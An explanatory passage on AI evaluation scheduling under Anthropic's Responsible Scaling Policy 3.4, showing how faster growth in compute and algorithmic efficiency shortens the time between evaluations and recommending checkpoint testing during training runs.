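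The newer rules set the schedule by the calendar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for the models it covers. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. These extra analyses reduce the danger of a long gap, but they depend on the company noticing the change, and the policy does not define "significantly" as a compute ratio.

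When progress speeds up, scale grows more in a fixed number of months. The policy gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective scale grows ninefold in the year and threefold in six months. If progress were twice as fast, effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. For the task with a 2% success rate and log-odds that grow by 2 per doubling of scale, a threefold increase in scale raises the success rate to 33%, and a ninefold increase raises it to 92%.

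Developers can shorten these steps without training extra models by testing checkpoints during a large run. If they use checkpoints as a warning system, they need to allow for some further improvement at the end of the run, when the learning rate drops.
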